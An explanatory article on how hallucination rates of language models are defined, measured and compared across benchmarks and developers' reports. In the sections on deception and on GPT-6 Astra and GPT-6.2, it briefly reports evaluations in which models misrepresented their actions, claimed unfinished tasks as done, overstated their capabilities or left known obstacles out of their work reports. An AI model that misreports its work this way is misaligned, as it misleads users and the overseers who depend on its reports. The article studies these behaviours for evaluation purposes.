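# Hallucination rates in language models: how they are measured, and when a low rate justifies using answers unchecked

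## What does a hallucination rate count?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from a large body of text and use them to produce new text. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false in ways a reader can't detect from the text alone. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, and developers often publish a hallucination rate, a percentage meant to show how common they are in a model's answers.

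In September 2026, OpenAI put the hallucination rate of its GPT-6 Astra model at 4.2%, against 12.2% for the model's predecessor. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Astra figure fell to 2% and returned to 4.2% within two days, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Such a figure is hard to interpret because "hallucination rate" can refer to at least four different fractions.

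### False statements, unsupported statements and deception

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. When its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by one of them, Adam Kalai, it confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. Under this definition, a statement is checked against the facts, and a library catalogue would be enough to check these titles.

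Other hallucinations concern a document, as when a model summarizes an article and adds something the article does not contain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called this a closed-domain hallucination, and called a confident false claim about the world an open-domain one. Researchers who study summaries count even a true addition as a hallucination, because the task was to report the source. Agreement with the source is usually called faithfulness. A sentence can therefore be a hallucination by one standard but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is true but counts as a hallucination when judged against the passage, which does not support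 it. Defining a hallucination as a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the source it was given does not support, covers both cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document for that family of models, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, such as a claim to have finished a task that it never finished. A hallucination such as a wrong birthday need not misrepresent either one, but in practice the two can be hard to separate. In one deception test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, and its earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time. OpenAI says that earlier models would "hallucinate answers" in this situation.

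Researchers still disagree on how to define hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that only 35% of papers at five major conferences with the word in their title define it as a confident or plausible error. Some philosophers reject the word, which comes from psychiatry, arguing that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews this objection.

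### Correct, wrong or abstained

A response to a factual question with one right answer can be correct, wrong, or an abstention, meaning that it gives no answer ("I don't know", or a request for more context). The shares of responses in these three categories add up to 100%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this split "deliberately simple". It has no obvious place for a hedged answer that begins "I would guess", or for an answer that is right but not precise enough. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth class for answers that are not precise enough. For example, if the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" counts as partially correct.

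These counts give several fractions. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share answered incorrectly. On short factual questions, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" to mean this error rate; the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, defines the term as answering the question incorrectly. The error rate among attempts is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer.

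Artificial Analysis instead leaves correct answers out of the denominator. The formula, given in Jackson and colleagues, is i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. This rate, called the Omniscience hallucination rate here, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. The firm also publishes a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, in which abstentions count as zero.

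Two small OpenAI models from 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, show how much the choice matters. OpenAI tested both without web access on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Santa Anna was vice president. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 and got 26 wrong, so its error rate among attempts is 26/48, or 54%. It answered incorrectly or abstained on 78, so its Omniscience hallucination rate is 26/78, or 33%. Its net score is 22 − 26 = −4. For o4-mini, the corresponding figures are 75/99 = 76%, 75/76 = 99% and 24 − 75 = −51. The table also includes the larger gpt-5-thinking, for which the GPT-5 System Card reports 55% correct and 40% wrong, leaving 5% for abstentions.

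| SimpleQA, no web access | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | 55% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% | 40% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% | 5% |
| Error rate among attempts | 54% | 76% | 42% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | 89% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | +15 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it does worse on every other measure. Its error rate is almost three times as high, while its error rate among attempts is only about 1.4 times as high. Most of gpt-5-thinking-mini's advantage comes from abstaining. In every 100 questions, it abstained on 51 more and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones, which looks like a better result overall unless accuracy is the only thing that counts.

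The error measures disagree when the mini model is compared with the larger gpt-5-thinking. The mini model has the lower error rate over all questions, at 26% against 40%, but gpt-5-thinking is wrong less often when it does answer, at 42% against 54%. The Omniscience hallucination rate heavily favours the mini model, while the net score favours gpt-5-thinking. These results differ because gpt-5-thinking gives far more right answers and also, since it hardly ever abstains, more wrong ones.

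Kalai and colleagues reran the two small models and found the same pattern, with error rates of 20.8% for the newer model and 76.8% for the older one. They then repeated the test with an instruction that abstaining would earn no credit. The newer model's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%, close to the older model's 79.3%. An error rate evidently reflects both the facts a model has learned and its readiness to answer, which an instruction can change.

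The denominator of the Omniscience hallucination rate, the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, shrinks as the model learns more, so the rate can rise even when the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its rate is 25/50, or 50%. If a later version gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on five, its rate is 15/20, or 75%. Something like this affects the best current models. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, which makes its Omniscience hallucination rate roughly 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest such rate, 4%, and a third model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the best net score, 54.

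A useless model can also have a low hallucination rate. One that abstained from every question would never hallucinate, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Long answers, search and confidence

A biography or legal memo contains many claims, so a single verdict on the whole text is crude. Evaluators can split the text into claims and report the share that are false (the claim-level rate), or they can report the share of responses that contain at least one false claim (the response-level rate).

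OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 documentation, gives both claim-level and response-level error rates for prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. For o3, the claim-level rate was 12.7% and the response-level rate was 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, they were 4.5% and 4.8%. The closeness of those last two numbers is misleading. The model's responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, so about 7.5 claims in all. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, around 29% of responses would contain an error. The reported response-level rate is lower partly because OpenAI counted only major errors in it, but counted both minor and major errors in the claim-level rate.

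Another part of the explanation may be that errors bunch together. In a small test of chatbots on document questions, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that responses with any hallucination contained four on average for Google's Gemini and 1.5 for ChatGPT. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which tested systems that retrieve legal documents before answering, found that unsupported claims more often occurred alone, but one answer had nine. Without knowing how errors bunch, one cannot convert a claim-level rate into a response-level rate or the reverse.

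The SimpleQA figures above come from closed-book tests, in which the models answered from what they had learned in training, without search or documents. The production figures come from ChatGPT with web search, which is on by default. Looking things up tends to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that it may not help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

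Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Such a model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have no calibration error.

### From an average to a single answer

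Unchecked use means acting on a model's output without a person or another system verifying it first. A patient who takes the dose a chatbot names is using its answer unchecked, and so is a company whose software copies a model's answers straight into its records. Whether unchecked use is reasonable depends on how likely the particular answer is to be wrong and on what happens if it is.

An average rate is only a loose guide to the first of these. One reason is that a person looking at an answer already knows that the model did not abstain. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered a SimpleQA question, it was wrong 54% of the time, more than twice the 26% that OpenAI published as its hallucination rate.

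Even the 54% is an average over a particular set of questions, many of them obscure, and the user's question may be much easier or harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong but are likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only once in the training text. An overall error rate of 5% could come from a rate of 1% on nine-tenths of the questions and 41% on the remaining tenth. A user who can tell which group a question belongs to has little use for the 5% figure, and one who can't may be taking a 41% risk while believing it is 5%.

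Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator, yet each adds one wrong answer to an ordinary error count. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a falling average can even increase the danger, because people who find a model truthful on subjects they know something about come to trust it on subjects where they would not notice a mistake.

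## How is hallucination measured in short answers, long texts and summaries?

A test of hallucination needs a set of prompts, something to check the answers against, and a grader. The grader is nearly always another language model, called a judge, because people take too long to mark thousands of answers every time a new model comes out. For short questions, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer written in advance. Long texts have no single right version, so the judge has to check their claims one by one, often with a web search. For summaries, the judge checks only against the document being summarized.

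### Short answers from memory

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, the test behind the table in the previous section. Annotators wrote questions that each had one answer, which would not change over time. For example, they had to ask "which city" Barack and Michelle Obama met in, because the answer to "where" could be Chicago or a law firm. Each annotator then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two annotators disagreed.

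A model taking the test gets only the question. The judge is a version of ChatGPT with grading instructions. It gets the model's response and the reference answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The instructions are strict about hedging. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect.

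OpenAI checked the finished SimpleQA test by having a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers reviewed the 56 and attributed 13 to the annotator, who had misread a source or left out part of the answer. Another 15 were correct answers that the judge had misgraded. The remaining 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. The test would therefore have marked about 4% of answers wrong even if the annotator had made no mistakes, so we can learn little about a model from an error rate of a few percent on SimpleQA.

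The test also has too many questions on some topics. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Their replacement, from Google, keeps 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled another question, which left 2,664. They then dropped questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers (leaving 1,855) and evened out the topics and types of answer (leaving 1,218). They discarded another 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Finally, they removed 73 questions that the leading models all got right.

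These steps changed the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model stayed the same. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted. Fixing the disputed answers and adding the ranges raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4, and removing the easy questions then lowered it to 55.6.

The 145 discarded questions were 12% of those left at that stage, far more than the 3% or so that OpenAI had estimated to be faulty. Part of the reason is probably that, when choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues had preferred ones that three leading models all got wrong. This favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty risks selecting faulty questions in the same way.

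Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 writes questions from facts in authoritative publications, then revises or discards the unclear ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' wording could suit OpenAI's models because GPT-5 writes them.

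The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grading is also more lenient on hedges than SimpleQA's. In one example from the original grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the response admits to not knowing but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, and the response counts as an abstention. Under SimpleQA's rules, a contradiction is an error even when hedged, so the same response might well be marked wrong. The instructions are strict about precision, however. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, the answer "1.5" is marked incorrect and adds to the hallucination rate, though few people would call it a hallucination.

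According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to show differences between models. It also added new questions, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and changed the judge from a Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

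Publishing some of the questions lets outsiders inspect the test, but it also lets developers train on them. Artificial Analysis therefore compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions when version 1.1 came out. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. The public questions are evidently a fair sample, so if a later model did much better on them than on the private ones, that would suggest it had been trained on them.

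All these tests select questions that models find hard, so they probably produce much higher error rates than everyday questions would. They also cover only answers of a few words, and Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on them also does well in long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a way to test this by asking a model five questions separately, then all five in a single query, and grading both sets of answers against the same references.

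### Long texts, claim by claim

The usual method for long texts goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It breaks a text into "atomic facts" and calculates what share of them a trusted source supports. The sentence "Robin Williams was an actor born in Chicago in 1951" contains three: his occupation, his birthplace and his year of birth. The original test checked biographies against Wikipedia.

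SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with web search. A language model splits the response into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops any facts that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs Google searches and decides whether the results support it.

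OpenAI grades ChatGPT conversations in much the same way. According to the GPT-5 System Card, a judge model with web access extracts the claims from each response and checks them for major and minor errors. People assessed the claims independently and agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may well be true, but the claim-level error rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking was 4.5%, and a rate that small depends heavily on who was right about the quarter of verdicts in dispute.

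A claim-level rate also ignores what a text leaves out. A model can lower its rate by writing less or by sticking to well-known facts. One remedy is to specify what the answer must contain. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks a subject at random from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For Robin Williams, these are his occupation, place of birth and children.

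The grading has two stages. The first sets aside abstentions and compares the response with the subject's Wikipedia description, to catch answers about the wrong person or thing. In the second, a small model trained to tell whether one text implies another checks the response for each of the three facts, and larger models check any it can't confirm. The two stages agreed with human verdicts 79% and 88% of the time, respectively. A missing detail counts against the model just as a false one does, which removes the incentive to say little. But the second stage checks only the three facts, so a false statement elsewhere in the 200 words can go unnoticed.

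For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his own biography and marked the results himself, which avoided the problem of finding a reliable source to check them against. Thirteen models made no false claims. The worst, gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten and invented an entire timeline. It also wrote the longest answer, about eight times as long as the shortest, which came from gpt-5-nano and contained no errors. These are counts of false claims rather than rates, so they partly reflect how much each model wrote. The test is also very small, since it covers only one person's biography.

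### Summaries and other answers from a document

The best-known test of faithfulness is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The longest are 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. The model must summarize each article in no more than a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge.

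The judge is HHEM, a model that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way, so it is a response-level rate. According to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party guide, the judge is now version 2.3 and Vectara last updated the rankings in May 2026.

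Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so it also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized. A summary can still pass if it misses the article's main point or repeats the article's mistakes.

Google's FACTS suite includes a similar faithfulness test called Grounding, now in its second version. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside three other tests, which cover closed-book questions, questions that need web search, and questions about images. In Grounding, the model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a human-written request about it, such as a question to answer or a passage to rewrite. A response fails if even one of its claims lacks support in the prompt. Because models tend to favour their own output, the test uses two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade every response and averages their scores.

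Vague answers would do well under this rule, so the FACTS judges also check whether the response does what the user asked. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the annual report, but the judges fail it because it doesn't explain the fall.

Models often rank differently on documents and on closed-book questions. In the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on Grounding, at 69.0% and 69.9%. On the closed-book test, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 30.7%. The smaller model rarely abstained, so it answered most of the rest wrongly. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the closed-book questions, with 57.1%, but scored only 36.2% on Grounding. When Vectara launched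 the new version of its leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a still smaller model, came first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

The tests measure different abilities. The closed-book questions in FACTS include the boiling point of triphosgene and who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. A model can answer these only if it has stored the fact, and Jackson and colleagues found that larger models store more. When the facts are in the prompt, a model can do well with very little knowledge, as long as it reports them accurately and adds nothing. Knowledge might even be a handicap, because under Vectara's instructions it is an error to add a true detail from memory. Closed-book scores are therefore of little use to a company that wants its own contracts summarized, and Vectara's scores are of little use to someone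 who asks a chatbot about history without search.

### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake: they miss hallucinations, and they flag good answers. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The rate that a test reports is then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

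Suppose a model hallucinates in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 contain a hallucination, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 answers, which is 999. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flagged answers contains a hallucination, and the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

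With this judge, a model that never hallucinated would still get a rate of 1%. Improvements are hard to detect when the true rate is already low, because halving it from 0.2% to 0.1% would lower the reported rate only from 1.18% to 1.09%. False alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out when the true rate is about 9%. Above that, missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, so the reported rate is too low.

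A specificity of 99% would be very good for a judge that checks answers against documents. Cheng and colleagues compared their candidate judges with human verdicts on 320 responses, of which people found 68 (21%) unfaithful. The GPT-5 judge caught 46 of the 68 but also flagged 69 of the 252 good responses, so it would have reported a rate of 36%. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge missed 35 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 42 good ones. Because these errors nearly cancel out, it would have reported 23%, close to the human figure, but they wouldn't cancel out on a set of responses with far fewer hallucinations.

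The table shows the measured performance of four judges and the hallucination rate each would report for a model that actually hallucinates in 1% of its responses.

| Judge | Hallucinations caught | Good responses wrongly flagged | Reported rate if the true rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FACTS documents | 68% | 27% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FACTS documents | 49% | 17% | 17% |
| FACTS judge for contradictions in answers about images | 78% | 18% | 18% |
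| o3-mini with human-annotated examples, summaries | 81% | 13% | 14% |

The last row comes from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Vectara and several universities. The researchers gave the judge nine other summaries of the same article, on which people had already marked the hallucinations. This helped a great deal, but works only for articles whose summaries people have annotated. The summaries were also unusually hard to grade because the set consists of articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed. A judge would probably do better on ordinary summaries.

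Some of the disagreement in that study was about definitions. The annotators had a separate label, "benign", for additions that were true but absent from the article. Tamber and colleagues left these cases out of their main accuracy figures. The judge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the other 50, so it did not consistently classify true additions as hallucinations or as acceptable.

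Tamber and colleagues also tested an open version of Vectara's own judge, HHEM-2.1-Open, on four sets of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where random guessing scores 50%) averaged 66% on whole summaries and 67% when it graded them claim by claim. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, reached 77%. At 66%, a true difference of ten percentage points between two models' hallucination rates would show up as about three. Vectara's leaderboard now uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be better. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested more recent detectors on answers drawn from documents and still found ample room for improvement.

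The percentage of responses on which a judge agrees with people, which researchers often quote, can hide all this. Among the judges that Cheng and colleagues tried, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older prompt had the highest agreement, at 81%, but it caught only 10 of the 68 unfaithful responses. A judge that passed everything would have scored 79%, because 79% of the responses were faithful. Cheng and colleagues rejected the Gemini judge because they chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful responses.

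Grading is easier when the judge is given the correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses and disagreed with the judge on only two. But a judge given a list of answers can still make many mistakes. Monperrus gave several judges the list of false claims he had found across all the biographies, and asked which of them appeared in each text. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each found 88% of them, but Gemini's flags were almost never wrong, while about a third of GPT-5.2's were. A judge that works from a list will also miss any falsehood that isn't on it.

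These errors affect models' scores more than their ranking, provided that the judge treats every model alike. If the two FACTS judges made errors at the same rate on the leaderboard as on the 320 test responses, a model whose answers were all faithful would score about 78%. The highest score on the leaderboard in December 2025 was 74.2%.

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use the same formula to estimate the true rate from the reported one. This works well enough when hallucinations are common, but when they are rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the exact specificity. In the example above, the reported rate was 1.09% and the true rate was 0.1%. If the evaluator had assumed a specificity of 99.2% instead of 99%, the estimate would have been 0.3%, three times the true rate.

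## How far have the rates fallen, and why do published figures disagree?

Two published hallucination rates can show an improvement only if they come from the same test. Changing the questions, the judge or the denominator can change the rate several-fold for the same model. Two sets of results cover most of the period since 2025. OpenAI has tested its new models against the ones they replaced, and Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience on models from all the main developers.

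### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI compared four models on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web search turned on. The share of claims that were false was about two thirds lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, the model it replaced, and the share of responses with a major error was more than three quarters lower. The faster gpt-5-main improved less on its predecessor, GPT-4o.

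All four models were given the same kind of prompts and graded the same way, so the comparison is fairly good evidence even though the judge makes mistakes. If the judge flagged correct claims as false equally often for all four, this would only make the improvement look smaller. The lower rates for gpt-5-thinking also did not come from much shorter lists of correct claims, since its responses contained 7.2 on average, compared with 7.7 for o3.

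The next figures came with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Aigazine, summarizing OpenAI's documentation, reported results for three successive models on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows these results below the August figures.

| Test | Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
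| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking is in both halves of the table. Between August and December, its claim-level rate fell by three quarters while its response-level rate rose by half. A change in the model itself would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so OpenAI most likely changed the prompts, the judge or the definition of an error. It may also have tested a later version of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a general caution that comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of them.

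On the December test alone, GPT-5.2 made 27% fewer false claims than GPT-5, and 21% fewer of its responses had a major error. Comparing the 4.5% from August with the 0.8% from December would instead suggest that false claims had fallen by 82% in four months. Against GPT-5.1, the reductions on the December test were 47% and 34%. They were larger because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so some of GPT-5.2's improvement only reversed that decline. Aigazine put the reduction at 30 to 40%, but the figure depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

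The 5.8% rate applies only to that mix of prompts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the same model had a rate of 38.2% with web search on HalluHard, a set of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming.

The figures on record for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, are relative reductions. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists OpenAI's claims that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to about 0.5%, and someone deciding whether to check a model's medical answers would need to know which.

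### What GPT-6 Astra's 4.2% measures

The best-known recent figures are 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They come from a table in OpenAI's announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, where they are labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) repeated them as the model's "hallucination rate" without naming the test.

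The test may have little to do with facts about the world. OpenAI listed it under alignment, among tests of whether the model oversteps its authority. The text on alignment in the same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI also reported there that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do, which is close to the ratio between this test's two figures (12.2 / 4.2 = 2.9).

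Two other honesty tests in the system card fit less well. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol was four times as likely as Astra to give a misleading report about coding work, and ten times as likely to fail to say that a search tool was unavailable. The 4.2% is therefore probably the share of cases in which Astra made a false claim about itself, such as offering to set a reminder when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI does not state the connection, but if this inference is right, the figure is very weak evidence of how often Astra gets a date or a dose wrong.

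Astra's 4.2% rate is also less precise than it looks. Forlini reported that OpenAI briefly changed it to 2% and Sol's to 9.4%, which made Sol's rate 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times. A company spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of a few points, about as large as the 4.2% itself, probably would not erase the eight-point difference between the two models, but it makes the difference between 2% and 4% close to meaningless.

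OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. It counted how many responses contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI expects the absolute rates on this set to be much higher than those in ordinary use, and warns against reading them as production rates.

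Collecting questions in this way can exaggerate the improvement between models as well as their error rates. Suppose an older and a newer model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors occur independently. On a test containing only questions the older model got wrong, the older model would get everything wrong and the newer one only about 10%, although they are equally reliable. The bias is much weaker if the flagged conversations came from models older than both. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the same document, explaining that earlier models do badly on a set of hostile prompts because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

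OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark. The benchmark gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that a version of the model for lawyers made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5.

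This comparison is also relative, and it is between a specialized product and a general one. The lawyers' version has its own legal search index and special instructions, which may account for much of the difference. The new release also did not improve on every kind of honesty. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

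### AA-Omniscience since November 2025

AA-Omniscience gives a more continuous record, because one firm has asked models from many developers the same kind of closed-book questions. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and four of the 40 models then scored above zero.

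The best scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43 on the September leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' original test. Version 1.1 replaced that test in October, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54.

When the Omniscience benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which appears as both 26% and 28% in the launch announcement. The lowest rate in April 2026 was 17%, for Grok 4.20, and on version 1.1 of the benchmark it is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The best accuracy rose from 39% for xAI's Grok 4 at the benchmark's launch to 57% for GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in April, and to 67% for Fable 5.1 in September.

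Small differences between these figures mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53% in November 2025 and 56% on Artificial Analysis's March 2026 leaderboard. The same leaderboard listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. This is probably a data error, since a model doesn't stop guessing altogether after its release. The move to version 1.1 adds more uncertainty because it lowered most models' scores, while Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46.

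Net scores and Omniscience hallucination rates both hide the number that matters most to many users, the share of all questions a model gets wrong. It is easy to recover. If A is the accuracy and N the net score, the share of wrong answers is A − N. If the accuracy is unknown but the Omniscience hallucination rate H is available, the share of wrong answers is H × (1 − A), so that:

N = A − H × (1 − A), and therefore A = (N + H) / (1 + H)

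For Gemini 4 Carbon, N is 0.54 and H is 0.11, which gives an accuracy of 0.65/1.11, or 59%. The model therefore got about 5% of all questions wrong.

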